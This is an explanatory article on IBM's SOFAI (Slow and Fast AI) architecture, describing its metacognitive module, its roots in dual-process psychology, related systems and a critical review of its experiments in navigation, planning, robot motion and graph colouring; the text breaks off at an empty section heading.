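# SOFAI: IBM's Slow and Fast AI architecture

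## The idea behind SOFAI and how the architecture works

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is a design for AI systems that combines two ways of solving a problem. A fast solver first answers every problem from past experience or training, without searching. A metacognitive module (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking) then evaluates that answer and decides whether to call a slow solver, which reasons or searches for a solution. Francesca Rossi, Grady Booch and colleagues at IBM and several universities began the work in 2020 and based the outline on a popular psychological account of how people make decisions.

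Their first paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020), starts from abilities that they found missing in the AI of the day, including generalising, explaining decisions, analysing causes, common sense and ethical reasoning. Researchers were then debating whether neural networks alone would ever supply these abilities, or whether machine learning needed to be combined with symbolic methods, which work by explicit rules and search. Booch and colleagues thought the combination more promising. They suggested taking guidance from human thought, conjecturing that if some feature of it makes people adaptable, a machine with the same feature might become adaptable too. The paper describes no working system, and most of it consists of ten groups of research questions, such as whether slow thinking in a machine should handle one thing at a time, as it does in people,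 and what should trigger the switch from fast to slow. One group concerns moral judgement. The name SOFAI and a definite architecture came a year later, when Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) described the metacognitive module in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*.

### Two kinds of thinking

The psychological account comes from Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which sorts human thought into two "systems". System 1 is quick, intuitive and often unconscious. It handles easy sums and reactions such as grabbing something that is about to fall, and it is sometimes wrong because it relies on short cuts. System 2 is slow and deliberate, takes full attention, and handles tasks like long arithmetic. With practice, skills can move from System 2 to System 1. A new and difficult problem goes to System 2, whose work leaves behind examples that System 1 can later reuse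 with little effort. Reading one's native language becomes a System 1 skill in this way, but for most people complicated arithmetic never does. Psychologists call accounts like this dual-process theories.

Booch and colleagues treat the two systems as metaphors for two broad classes of information processing. They draw only a "very loose parallel" with AI, matching System 1 to machine learning and System 2 to logic, search and planning. The parallel is loose partly because System 1 in people has some grasp of causes and some common sense, which they did not see in machine learning. The two human systems also work together, with System 2 often relying on System 1 for hunches about where to search.

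### What happens to a problem

SOFAI sends a problem straight to the fast solver. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assume that this solver runs in constant time, regardless of the problem's size. It returns an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is its own estimate of how good the answer is. The slow solver stays idle unless the metacognitive module starts it.

The module works in two phases because careful judging also takes time. Phase 1 is a quick check. In the 2021 version, the module first checks whether enough time and memory remain for both phases. If not, it keeps the fast answer. Otherwise, it compares the confidence with the expected reward for the task. If the confidence is high enough, the module accepts the answer. If not, phase 2 begins.

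Phase 2 weighs gain against cost. Let *F* be the reward that past records lead the module to expect from the fast solver's proposed action, *c* the confidence, *S* the reward it expects from the slow solver, and *k* the expected cost of running the slow solver. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues multiply the fast action's expected value by the confidence, a cautious choice that they present as provisional. The module therefore calls the slow solver when

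*S* − *c* × *F* > *k*

and otherwise keeps the fast answer. Take some invented numbers: *F* = 8, *S* = 9, *k* = 3. At a confidence of 0.5 the gain is 9 − 4 = 5, more than the cost, and the slow solver runs. At 0.9 the gain is only 1.8 and it stays off. A lot hangs on *c*, then. A fast solver that reports 0.9 for bad answers will keep the slow solver out of the way, at least until its poor results accumulate in the records and pull *F* down.

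*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the design and describes a slightly different procedure. Phase 1 uses the fast solver's answer, confidence and past behaviour, along with a preset quality threshold. It can also call the slow solver directly when a task requires a fully correct answer, as planning problems often do. Phase 2 then matters only for tasks where a partly correct answer has some value.

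Between problems, the module also carries out reflection and learning. In reflection, it has the slow solver redo already solved problems alone and compares the results with what the system originally produced. Depending on the difference, it may adjust the parameters that make phase 2 more or less likely to call the slow solver. In learning, it uses the experience gained to update its records and the fast solver. The fast solver thus learns from cases that the slow solver worked out, much as skills pass from slow to fast thinking in people.

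### The three models and the separate module

All of this requires a memory, which SOFAI divides into three models. The model of self records the solvers' past decisions, the time and memory they used and the rewards they earned. It also records the resources now available and those the module itself has used in the past. The model of the world covers the tasks, the environment and the actions open to the solvers. The model of others contains knowledge and beliefs about other agents in the same environment. Not every system needs all three. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) left out the model of others when they built the grid navigation system in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*.

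Phase 2 depends mostly on the model of self, because it needs good records for its calculations. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assume enough past experience with *exactly the same* problem and leave aside how to recognise a similar one. This is a large omission, because a new problem has no records to use when a sound decision about calling the slow solver is most needed.

Fabiano and colleagues keep the metacognitive module separate from the solvers partly because, in brain-imaging research, metacognition appears distinct from memory, perception and reasoning. They also observe that people still make many of the intelligent choices around a language model, such as how to prompt it, and that such models are hard to govern. They take this as grounds for an independent judge. Their best reason is an engineering one. They want users to be able to add and remove solvers over time, and since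 a solver can't be expected to keep track of which others are available, another component has to do it.

### SOFAI among its relatives

SOFAI usually counts as neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines learned neural networks with symbolic rules, search or logic. A typical version uses a language model as the fast solver and a classical planner as the slow one. But Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, warn against treating learning and symbolic reasoning as the only possible forms of fast and slow thinking, and some versions of SOFAI fit the neurosymbolic label badly. In the grid system, for example, the slow solver is a mathematical model of how people choose among options. Rossi (2024), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, described generative AI as having fast thinking but no slow thinking. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long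 chains of reasoning before they answer, have made that view hard to maintain. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses such models as the slow solver, so both solvers are neural. SOFAI specifies the order in which the solvers run and what decides between them, but not what they are made of.

Computer scientists were choosing among solvers long before SOFAI. Different algorithms do best on different instances of a hard problem, so it helps to keep several, often called a portfolio, and pick one for each instance. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as building a selector from a set of instances, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance. The selector assigns an algorithm to each instance so that overall performance is as good as possible. SOFAI's designers said in 2021 and 2022 that their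 module does something different because of the character of the fast and slow solvers and the way the module controls them. In 2023 they called the module "structurally and conceptually different" from portfolio selection but did not elaborate.

The reason holds for the textbook selector, which chooses a solver from quickly computed features of an instance before any solver has run, whereas SOFAI's module already has an answer and a confidence level to use. But some practical selectors run solvers earlier. Kerschke and colleagues describe leading systems that begin with a "pre-solving" phase, in which a schedule of solvers handles easy instances before the selector computes any features. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012) also covers online selection, where the selector stays involved after solving has started. And one of the main approaches to selection is to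 predict how well each algorithm will do and choose the one with the best prediction, which is close to what phase 2 does.

SOFAI still differs in that it can accept an imperfect answer and can turn the slow solver's results into experience for the fast one. These look like differences of degree, and the older field's measures still apply to SOFAI. That field expects a selector at least to beat the best single solver. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that solver and a perfect selector it closes, and the best selectors for combinatorial problems have closed between 25% and 96% of it. Rossi summarises the SOFAI experiments as producing better decisions than each of the individual solvers, which is the minimum standard.

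LLM-Modulo, a framework from Arizona State University, begins from a similar picture of language models. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, call the language model a "pseudo System 1", good at guessing plans and unable to vouch for them. In their design the model proposes a plan and a bank of external critics examines it. If a critic that tests correctness objects, a controller gathers the complaints into a new prompt and the model tries again. No plan gets out until every such critic has passed it, so any guarantee comes from the checkers and none from the language model. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of a set of block-stacking problems. With a plan validator as critic, the success rate in that domain reached 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions it reached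 only about 10%, because the model rarely guessed anything plausible. (These were models of 2023 and 2024, and the flat claim in the paper's title no longer holds.)

The original SOFAI gives the fast solver no feedback; a feedback loop was added only in 2025. Instead, it passes the problem to a slow solver that can finish the job. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately left such a solver out of their system because it would limit the kinds of problem one can pose and might need a very long search. As a result, their system has no answer if the model never guesses right. SOFAI has a different weakness, which is that it may accept an answer because the fast solver is confident in it. Kambhampati found that GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it criticised its own colourings, because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them. This is a good reason to separate the judge from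 the solver, as SOFAI does, but it supports a judge that can check the answer more than one that relies on a confidence score.

*SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is closer to SOFAI in spirit. It presents an agent for ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity. A small language model, trained on successful runs, chooses each action until five steps pass without reward, the chosen action is invalid, the next action is critical (such as giving the final result), or something unexpected happens. GPT-4 then plans a series of actions, and the small model takes over again when they run out. Together, the two models averaged 84.7 points out of 100 over 30 types of task. The small model alone averaged 49.2, and ReAct, which calls GPT-4 at every step, averaged 36.4. SwiftSage also used less than half as many GPT-4 tokens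 per action as ReAct.

In 2025, Fabiano and colleagues cited SwiftSage's switching rules as a precedent for separate metacognition. The rules are far simpler than SOFAI's. They don't use confidence, estimate the resources a solver will need, or keep a long-term record of how each solver has done. SwiftSage worked well with only four handwritten rules, which is encouraging for fast-and-slow designs but raises some doubt about how much SOFAI's extra machinery is needed. Lin and colleagues, who developed SwiftSage, would prefer a switch that the system learns.

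Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, gives its two parts different jobs, whereas SOFAI's two solvers both attempt the whole problem and the module keeps one answer. As *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, a symbolic engine derives everything that follows from the premises. It cannot add new points to the figure, which hard proofs often require, so a language model suggests some and the engine tries again, until it reaches the conclusion. This also reverses SOFAI's order, since the deliberate engine goes first and the intuitive language model helps when the engine gets stuck. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a successor with a stronger language model and a faster engine.

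Fabiano and colleagues next want to move SOFAI towards solvers that complement each other, and they give AlphaGeometry as an example. The success of such a pairing may not depend on its learned half. *AI for Mathematics* also reports on HAGeo, which likewise performs at gold-medal level but picks its extra points using simple heuristics, such as midpoints and reflections, rather than a neural network.

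### How much the psychology can support

Psychologists disagree about whether thinking comes in two kinds. Melnikoff and Bargh argued against the idea in "The Mythical Number Two" and again later in 2018 in *The Insidious Number Two*. The usual split assumes that four features go together: whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown these features to correlate, that there are good reasons to think they do not, and that the features themselves are not coherent, so the field should abandon the typology. Five defenders replied that a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature correlated with nothing else yields no predictions. SOFAI most resembles the version of dual-process theory that Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defended in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher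 Cognition*, where quick, autonomous processes supply a default response and slower reasoning may intervene.

Little of this affects SOFAI as engineering. Someone who pairs a language model with a planner picks the parts for their speed and reliance on experience, so they don't have to discover whether those properties go together. SOFAI's designers don't insist on the usual pairing either, since they allow that a fast solver may be better for some tasks and that the slow solver may finish first on a very easy problem.

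Another criticism, more relevant to SOFAI, comes from De Neys (2023). *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* disputes the idea that certain answers are available only to deliberation. In some experiments, people answer a puzzle immediately, under time pressure or with their memory occupied, and then answer again without those limits. Those whose final answer is right often got it right the first time. In one large study of classic reasoning puzzles, restricting deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys also asks how a reasoner knows when to start deliberating. If the signal is a clash between the intuitive answer and the deliberate one, the reasoner must have deliberated already. Adding a "System 3" to monitor the other two does not solve this, because it would also need the deliberate answer first.

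SOFAI's module looks rather like that System 3. It avoids the circle because it decides from confidence, past results and sometimes an external check, without first comparing the two solvers' answers. De Neys's own solution is partly similar. It defines uncertainty as *U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|, where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths, from 0 to 1, of two competing intuitions, and deliberation starts when *U* crosses a threshold. With a single intuition of strength 0.8, *U* is 0.2, and the rule works much like the confidence test in phase 1. With two rival intuitions of 0.8 and 0.7, *U* is 0.9, although either alone would give only 0.2 or 0.3. A system with one fast solver cannot detect such a conflict. Booch and colleagues suggested something similar in 2020, writing that diverging suggestions from System 1 may call for careful reasoning, but the 2021 design left out several fast solvers for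 simplicity.

SOFAI's designers respond to doubts about the psychology by saying that they never meant it to copy the brain's neurology or physiology. Fabiano and colleagues say that it simulates how the two modes interact in human decision making. This answers objections about neurons but not the psychologists' objections, which are about decision making, where SOFAI does claim a likeness. Fabiano and colleagues also appeal to brain imaging themselves when they defend the separate module. Their case would be stronger if they argued from efficiency alone, since it makes sense to try the fast method first and use the slow one when the extra time and computation are likely to be worthwhile.

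The argument from human minds depends on the two modes of thought causing people to adapt and generalise, but psychologists still dispute whether the modes exist in the form Kahneman described. The analogy is a fair reason to build a system and measure it, but it doesn't establish that the system will do well. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues were similarly cautious in 2021, when they wrote that they hoped the architecture would prove more flexible, faster and better at making decisions than a system with a single mode.

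## Experiments in which the module chooses between two solvers

In *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024), SOFAI's designers report that they first tried the architecture, before adding feedback, on grid navigation and planning. A related system from 2026 applies the architecture to robot motion.

### Crossing a grid

Ganapini and colleagues built the navigation system in 2022. The system must get from a start cell to a goal cell on a 9 by 9 grid, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Each move loses 4 points, breaking a constraint loses 50 and reaching the goal earns 10. A constraint can apply to a particular cell, to all cells of a certain colour or to a direction, so moving left, for example, might lose points anywhere on the grid. One move in ten ends in a random neighbouring cell. A path of eight moves that breaks no constraints therefore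 scores −22, and a single violation lowers the score to −72.

The fast solver looks up what happened after past moves from the current cell and picks the move with the best expected reward, weighted by confidence. Confidence is high when the system has usually made that move there and the rewards have varied little. A move that the system has nearly always made would therefore get high confidence even if it had the same bad result each time.

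The slow solver is multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a model of human choice. Ganapini and colleagues explain it with the example of a student choosing lunch. The student rates a salad 1 for taste and 5 for health, a burrito 5 and 1, and vegetable pasta 2 and 3. At each instant the student attends to either taste or health, selected at random, and compares each dish with the average of the others on that quality. When the student attends to taste, the burrito gains 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 points, the salad loses 2.5 and the pasta loses 1. These amounts add up over time, similar dishes lower each other's totals, and the student chooses the first dish to reach a threshold. The model reproduces some known departures from rational choice, such as people's preference for compromise options.

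On the grid, the options are the available moves. Each has two ratings, one for how good it is on the real grid and one for how good it would be without constraints. Both ratings come from earlier reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The slow solver weighs the moves deliberately, but it also depends on experience, and it starts with knowledge of the grid that the fast solver has to collect as it goes.

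At each move, the module goes through the two phases of the general design. In an example with invented numbers, the system has plenty of experience in the current cell, and the fast solver proposes a move with a confidence of 0.3. This is below the threshold of 0.4, so phase 2 begins. The module calculates the cost of the slow solver by dividing the time it usually needs by the time left. If it usually needs 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds remain, the cost is 0.1. If the expected reward is −60 with the slow solver and −90 with the fast solver's move, the gain is 30. Dividing the gain by the cost gives 300, which is above the threshold of 0, so the slow solver runs. If only 0.1 seconds remained, the cost would be 2. The module rules out the slow solver when the cost is above 1, because it could not finish in time, so the module would use the fast solver's move.

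With a threshold of 0, however, dividing by the cost makes no difference, because any positive gain gives a positive ratio. A gain of one point would have started the slow solver just as a gain of 30 would. In the 2022 experiments, the module therefore checked whether there was time for the slow solver but did not really weigh its cost against its benefit. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, changed the rule so that the module calls the slow solver if the gain is at least the cost minus a correction, which comes from reflection on earlier paths. If the gain, rescaled to be comparable with the cost, is 0.05 and the cost is 0.1, the fast move stands when there is no correction. If reflection has found that the slow solver would have done better lately and the correction is therefore 0.06, the slow solver runs.

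In 2022, Ganapini and colleagues generated 1,000 paths on each of ten random grids. SOFAI earned more reward and took less time than either solver alone. At first it mostly used the slow solver, but after about 450 paths it used the fast one more often. The fast solver did badly alone because it could learn only from its own poor paths. Within SOFAI it could learn from a record that came largely from the slow solver, so the system moved from slow to fast thinking, as its designers had hoped.

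They also reported that SOFAI's paths were more human-like than the fast solver's. They judged human-likeness by comparison with paths that MDFT produced, and did not have people navigate the grid. Because MDFT is SOFAI's own slow solver and chooses many of its moves, SOFAI's paths were bound to resemble MDFT's, so the result is little evidence that they resemble people's.

Fabiano and colleagues published fuller figures in 2025, averaged over 500 paths on each of ten grids.

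| Solver | Path length | Reward | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 21.55 | −621.68 | 26.28 |
| Slow solver alone | 11.47 | −208.07 | 235.84 |
| SOFAI | 16.31 | −156.37 | 99.61 |

They write that SOFAI does better than either solver alone "in all the considered criteria", but it beats both only on reward. Its paths are longer than the slow solver's, and it takes almost four times as long as the fast solver. Rewards also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 283 for SOFAI and 437 for the slow solver. The averages would still be fairly precise if the 5,000 paths were independent, but paths on the same grid share its constraints, and SOFAI's later paths build on its earlier ones, so the evidence is closer to ten cases than to 5,000.

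The same figures appear in the paper by Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, along with results for four other fast solvers that make some of their moves at random. SOFAI did best with the one that moves at random a quarter of the time, averaging a reward of −121.50, a path length of 9.44 and a time of 70 milliseconds. It beat the slow solver on all three measures, though the fast solver alone was still quicker. A little randomness probably helps because a solver that always repeats its best known move can get stuck in a loop.

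The module's choices also depended on the quality of the fast solver. When all the fast solver's moves were random, the module kept using mostly the slow solver. When a quarter were random, it mostly used the fast solver almost from the start, and when none were, it switched to the fast solver after about 150 paths. Raising the risk-aversion setting from lowest to highest increased the slow solver's share of the moves from 22% to 34% and cut violations from 1.75 to 0.94 per path.

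A separate set of runs in the same paper weakens the claim about reward. With four constrained directions, as in the main experiment, the slow solver alone averaged −157.71, while the best of 30 SOFAI variants averaged −195.66 in about a third of the time. With three constrained directions, the best SOFAI variant and the slow solver had nearly equal rewards, at −38.42 and −40.26, but SOFAI took 12 milliseconds against 63. Across these experiments, SOFAI saved time much more consistently than it improved reward. With three constrained directions and no randomness in the fast solver, reflection lowered the average reward and added time at every setting tested, so Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues go too far in saying that reflection helped on every measure.

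### Making plans

A planner receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For SOFAI's fast solver, the team developed Plansformer by further training CodeT5, a language model for computer code, on planning problems and their solutions. They reasoned that the formal language of planning problems resembles code. Plansformer writes a plan in about two seconds. Its confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to each piece of the plan while writing it.

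In their 2023 study, Fabiano and colleagues also tried a simpler fast solver that finds the most similar problem in memory and reuses its plan. Once the fast solver has a track record, the module in this study, Plan-SOFAI, multiplies the solver's confidence by the average correctness score of its past plans and compares the product with a threshold of 0.6. Using invented numbers again, a confidence of 0.9 and an average past score of 0.6 give 0.54, which sends the problem to phase 2. The module also tests any plan before using it and by default accepts one that meets at least half of the goals.

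One set of problems came from epistemic planning, where the goals concern what agents know. Several agents are in two rooms, one of which contains a locked box with a coin in it. They can open the box, look inside, announce what they saw or distract one another. A goal might be for one agent to learns which way up the coin lies while another stays ignorant. These problems are very hard to solve. With a limit of 90 seconds per problem, the specialised planner EFP 2.0 solved 149 of 240. Plan-SOFAI, which used EFP 2.0 as its slow solver and drew on old plans for its fast one, solved 222. It took 14 seconds on average, compared with 43 for EFP 2.0 alone.

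The two totals use different standards of success, though. EFP 2.0 had to meet all the goals, whereas Plan-SOFAI needed to meet only half and could also fall back on an old plan when the planner ran out of time. It adopted old plans for 86 problems, and the reported averages imply that these met about two thirds of their goals. As a control, Fabiano and colleagues tested a version that picks its old plans at random, which solved 181 problems. Random choice was therefore enough for 32 of the 73 extra problems. Choosing by similarity accounts for the other 41, which is still a substantial effect.

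When the system combined two measures of similarity, it adopted more old plans (115) but solved fewer problems (197). Fabiano and colleagues think it called the planner too rarely to build up good experience. If they are right, accepting a fast solver's answers too often can do harm when that solver learns from the slow one.

The other set consisted of 700 problems in Blocksworld, where a mechanical arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The slow solver was Fast Downward, a widely used symbolic planner, which solved 586 within the limit of 60 seconds each. SOFAI solved 587 with random old plans and 593 with similar ones, so memory contributed almost nothing. It solved 671 with Plansformer but took longer on average, 18.7 seconds against 12.3. The looser standard again affects this count, and the average share of goals met rose less, from 0.84 to 0.89.

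For the 2025 article, Fabiano and colleagues required fully correct plans and widened the test to six kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each. They paired Plansformer with Fast Downward, set to look for the shortest plan, and separately with LPG, a local-search planner that often returns longer plans. The module now judges a plan by simulating it rather than by confidence. It accepts the plan if every goal is met, and otherwise calls the slow solver if there seems to be enough time. The table gives averages over the six kinds of problem, and "optimal" means as short as possible.

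| Planner | Time (seconds) | Correct plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 | 70.83% | 68.00% |
| Fast Downward alone | 17.07 | 76.17% | 76.17% |
| LPG alone | 0.66 | 100% | 45.50% |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 8.72 | 84.33% | 81.00% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.17% |

SOFAI with Fast Downward produced more correct plans than either of its parts, in half the time Fast Downward took alone. Some gain in correct plans is almost inevitable, because trying one solver after the other solves every problem that either can solve, provided the check is exact and there is time for both. The whole gain over Fast Downward came from two of the six kinds of problem. SOFAI solved 83% of Blocksworld problems against Fast Downward's 51%, and 23% of Briefcaseworld problems against 6%. On the other four kinds, Fast Downward already solved everything in about a tenth of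 a second, while SOFAI took about two seconds because it had to wait for Plansformer.

Fabiano and colleagues also ran Fast Downward in a weaker configuration than they needed to. Planners of this type normally search with a heuristic, an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal, but theirs used a "blind" heuristic, which offers no guidance. Gestrin and Seipp (2026) compared heuristics on 720 tasks in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*. The blind heuristic solved 116, while two established ones, landmark-cut and FF, solved 280 and 350. Those runs accepted any valid plan, so the results do not apply directly to a search for the shortest plan. But Helmert and Domshlak (2011) had already shown that an optimal planner built on Fast Downward and using landmark-cut was highly competitive with the best of its time. With landmark-cut, the gap might well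 have been much smaller.

The LPG results are harder to reconcile with the idea that slow solvers need a fast partner. LPG solved every problem by itself in about a quarter of SOFAI's time, so "slow solver" is a misnomer here. SOFAI's advantage is that it finds shorter plans. Plansformer's correct plans are nearly always optimal, and by using them first SOFAI raised the share of optimal plans from 45.5% to 76.17%. This is the most convincing result in the article, and a user who cares about plan length might be happy to wait 1.8 seconds for it. A fairer comparison would give LPG the same 1.8 seconds to look for shorter plans. Fabiano and colleagues also call SOFAI with LPG the best system for optimality, although SOFAI with Fast Downward scores higher in their own table, at 81%.

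Language models have become much better at planning since Plansformer. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 360 new tasks. It solved 245, while the best symbolic planner solved 234. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with 4 to 13 in SOFAI's. When they replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. Symbolic planners remain clearly better at finding optimal plans and use far less computing power, often finishing in seconds on one processor core where a large language model needs a cluster of specialised chips. With a model like Gemini in the system, it would make more sense to change SOFAI's division of labour, running the symbolic planner first and saving the language model for tasks the planner cannot solve.

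### Moving robots

*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) applied the design to steering a simulated robot around obstacles. Francesco Fabiano is the first author of both SOFAI planning studies, but Yan and Abate worked on neither, so the test is partly independent. The fast solver is a small neural network that proposes each movement from the nearby obstacles and the direction of the goal. The researchers tried two standard methods as the slow solver. Predictive control repeatedly optimises a stretch of the path ahead, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation. A safety filter adjusts only the next movement to keep the robot clear of obstacles, and takes much less computation. The module accepts the network's path only if a check confirms that it reaches the goal without a collision.

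The researchers tested each system on 500 layouts in each of six families, from open spaces to mazes. Their quality score combines the length and smoothness of a successful path with its distance from obstacles.

| System | Success | Average time (seconds) | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 36.4% | 0.23 | 0.601 |
| Safety filter alone | 82.0% | 0.66 | 0.795 |
| Predictive control alone | 84.8% | 5.71 | 0.844 |
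| Network, then safety filter | 84.1% | 0.98 | 0.734 |
| Network, then predictive control | 85.1% | 4.98 | 0.780 |

Adding the network to predictive control reduced the running time by 13% and barely changed the success rate. The saving came almost entirely from layouts with a lot of open space or many small obstacles, where the average time fell by more than half. In a long slalom the network almost always failed, and the combined system was slightly slower than predictive control alone. The slowest tenth of cases also got slower overall, because the system runs both solvers whenever it rejects the network's path. Adding the network to the safety filter raised the success rate by two points but increased the running time by half. Yan and colleagues conclude that whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends largely on the difference in running time between the two solvers. They prefer the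 version with predictive control. The version with the safety filter looks at least as attractive, since it comes within one point of the same success rate in a fifth of the time, though with rougher paths.

This study also has the best evidence that a fast solver can learn from a slow one. After every 100 layouts, the researchers retrained the network on the slow solver's successes and tested it alone on layouts it had never trained on. In the grid experiments, by contrast, the fast solver only had to remember the grid it was already on. When the slow solver was the safety filter, the network's success rate rose from 36.3% to 49.5%. With predictive control, it rose only from 25.8% to 30.3%, and on layouts with a series of walls it fell from 12.6% to 4.4%. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the network reacts to its immediate surroundings, so it can imitate the filter's short corrections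 but not a route that depends on the whole layout.

They also tried starting predictive control from the network's rejected path instead of from scratch. This did not consistently save time, and it lowered the success rate from 85.1% to 83.6%, apparently because a bad path can lead the optimiser back to where the network had failed.

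## Experiments in which the module sends feedback to a language model

In the navigation and planning systems, the module could either accept the fast solver's answer or replace it. Vedant Khandelwal of the University of South Carolina, working with Rossi and others, added the option of sending feedback in *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (posted in 2024, revised in 2025). The fast solver is now a general language model. The module scores its answer, lists the mistakes and prompts the fast solver to try again. The module calls the slow solver only if the answers stop improving or the attempts run out. This version, called SOFAI-v2, uses a loop much like LLM-Modulo's, with a slow solver as a fallback.

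### One round of feedback

The experiments tested SOFAI-v2 on graph colouring. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The task is to give every vertex one of *k* colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, or to report that no such colouring exists. In exam timetabling, for example, the vertices are exams, edges join exams that share a student, and the colours are time slots. The correctness score is the share of edges whose ends differ in colour, and SOFAI-v2 accepts a colouring only if the score is 1.

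In a graph-colouring problem with five vertices, edges A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E, and three colours, the language model might give colour 1 to A, B and E and colour 2 to C and D. A–B and C–D clash, but the other three of the five edges are fine, so the score is 0.6. The module sends feedback listing A–B and C–D as adjacent pairs with the same colour. It may also include a small solved example taken from the same graph. If the model then changes B to colour 3 and D to colour 1, both clashes disappear, but D now has the same colour as E, so the score rises to 0.8. Because the score has risen, the loop continues, and giving E colour 2 solves the problem.

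With only two colours the problem has no solution, because A, B and C are all adjacent to one another. Khandelwal and colleagues use this unsolvable version to illustrate their feedback, but the printed message wrongly reports a clash between B and C, which have different colours, and omits the one between C and D. The error may be only in the illustration, but the feedback loop depends on the checker being correct.

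### SOFAI-v2 on solvable and unsolvable graphs

The fast solver in SOFAI-v2 is Mistral-7B, a small open language model. It gets up to five attempts and is also given past solutions for similar graphs. The slow solver is a symbolic algorithm called DSATUR. At each step, DSATUR picks the vertex whose neighbours already have the largest number of different colours, since that vertex has the fewest choices left, and it backtracks when it gets stuck. If it tries every possibility without success, it has proved that no colouring exists.

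Khandelwal and colleagues generated random graphs of 5 to 50 vertices and allowed 200 seconds for each. They report that their system had a 10.5% higher success rate than DSATUR and was up to 30% faster.

| Vertices | Solvable: DSATUR | Solvable: SOFAI-v2 | Unsolvable: Mistral alone | Unsolvable: DSATUR | Unsolvable: SOFAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
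| 15 | 80% | 80% | 38% | 77% | 94% |
| 20 | 5% | 7% | 46% | 4% | 76% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 54% | 0% | 73% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 54% |

Nearly all of SOFAI-v2's advantage over DSATUR comes from graphs that have no solution. On solvable graphs, SOFAI-v2 beat DSATUR only at 20 vertices, by about two points, and it coloured none with 30 or more vertices.

This matters because a colouring is easier to check than a statement that none exists. The module can check a colouring by looking at each edge, but to check that no colouring exists it would generally have to search, which is the slow solver's job. SOFAI-v2 accepts the answer "not solvable" from either solver without proof, so a program that always gave that answer would score 100% on the unsolvable graphs. DSATUR finished none of the unsolvable graphs with 30 or more vertices, so every success on those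 is an unproved answer from the language model. The loop also pushes the model towards this answer, because on an unsolvable graph the module rejects every colouring until the model answers "not solvable", which counts as a success.

Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that the model's answers aren't arbitrary, because success varies systematically with the size and density of the graph. The results on small graphs are better evidence for their view. If the model had often called solvable graphs unsolvable, SOFAI-v2 should have failed on some that DSATUR could colour, yet it matched DSATUR at 5, 10 and 15 vertices. Above that size, the results can't settle the question because the solvers coloured hardly any graphs.

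The scoring was also generous, since a problem counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. A model with an independent 30% chance of solving a problem on each run has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of solving it at least once in three runs. DSATUR is deterministic, so repeated runs don't improve its score.

The 30% saving in time comes from separate runs without a time limit, in which SOFAI-v2 averaged 14,103 seconds on unsolvable 50-vertex graphs and DSATUR averaged 19,921. This saving would make sense if the system skips the search whenever the model answers that a graph is unsolvable. The 10% saving on solvable graphs of the same size is surprising, because the model had coloured none of these in the runs with a time limit, and failed attempts should only add time. Mistaken "not solvable" answers may have cut the search short.

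DSATUR's results look poor, too. It coloured only 5% of the solvable 20-vertex graphs in 200 seconds, though graphs that small are normally easy for exact methods. A likely reason is that it tries each unused colour separately, which repeats the same work many times because colours are interchangeable. The published description of the algorithm contains no rule to prevent this. As with the blind heuristic in the planning experiments, a better symbolic solver might remove much of SOFAI-v2's advantage.

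The best evidence that feedback helps comes from the smallest solvable graphs, where the module has checked every colouring counted as a success. On five-vertex graphs, the language model's success rate rose from about 20% on the first attempt to nearly 80% by the fifth. DSATUR colours all of those graphs in about a thousandth of a second.

### SOFAI-LM

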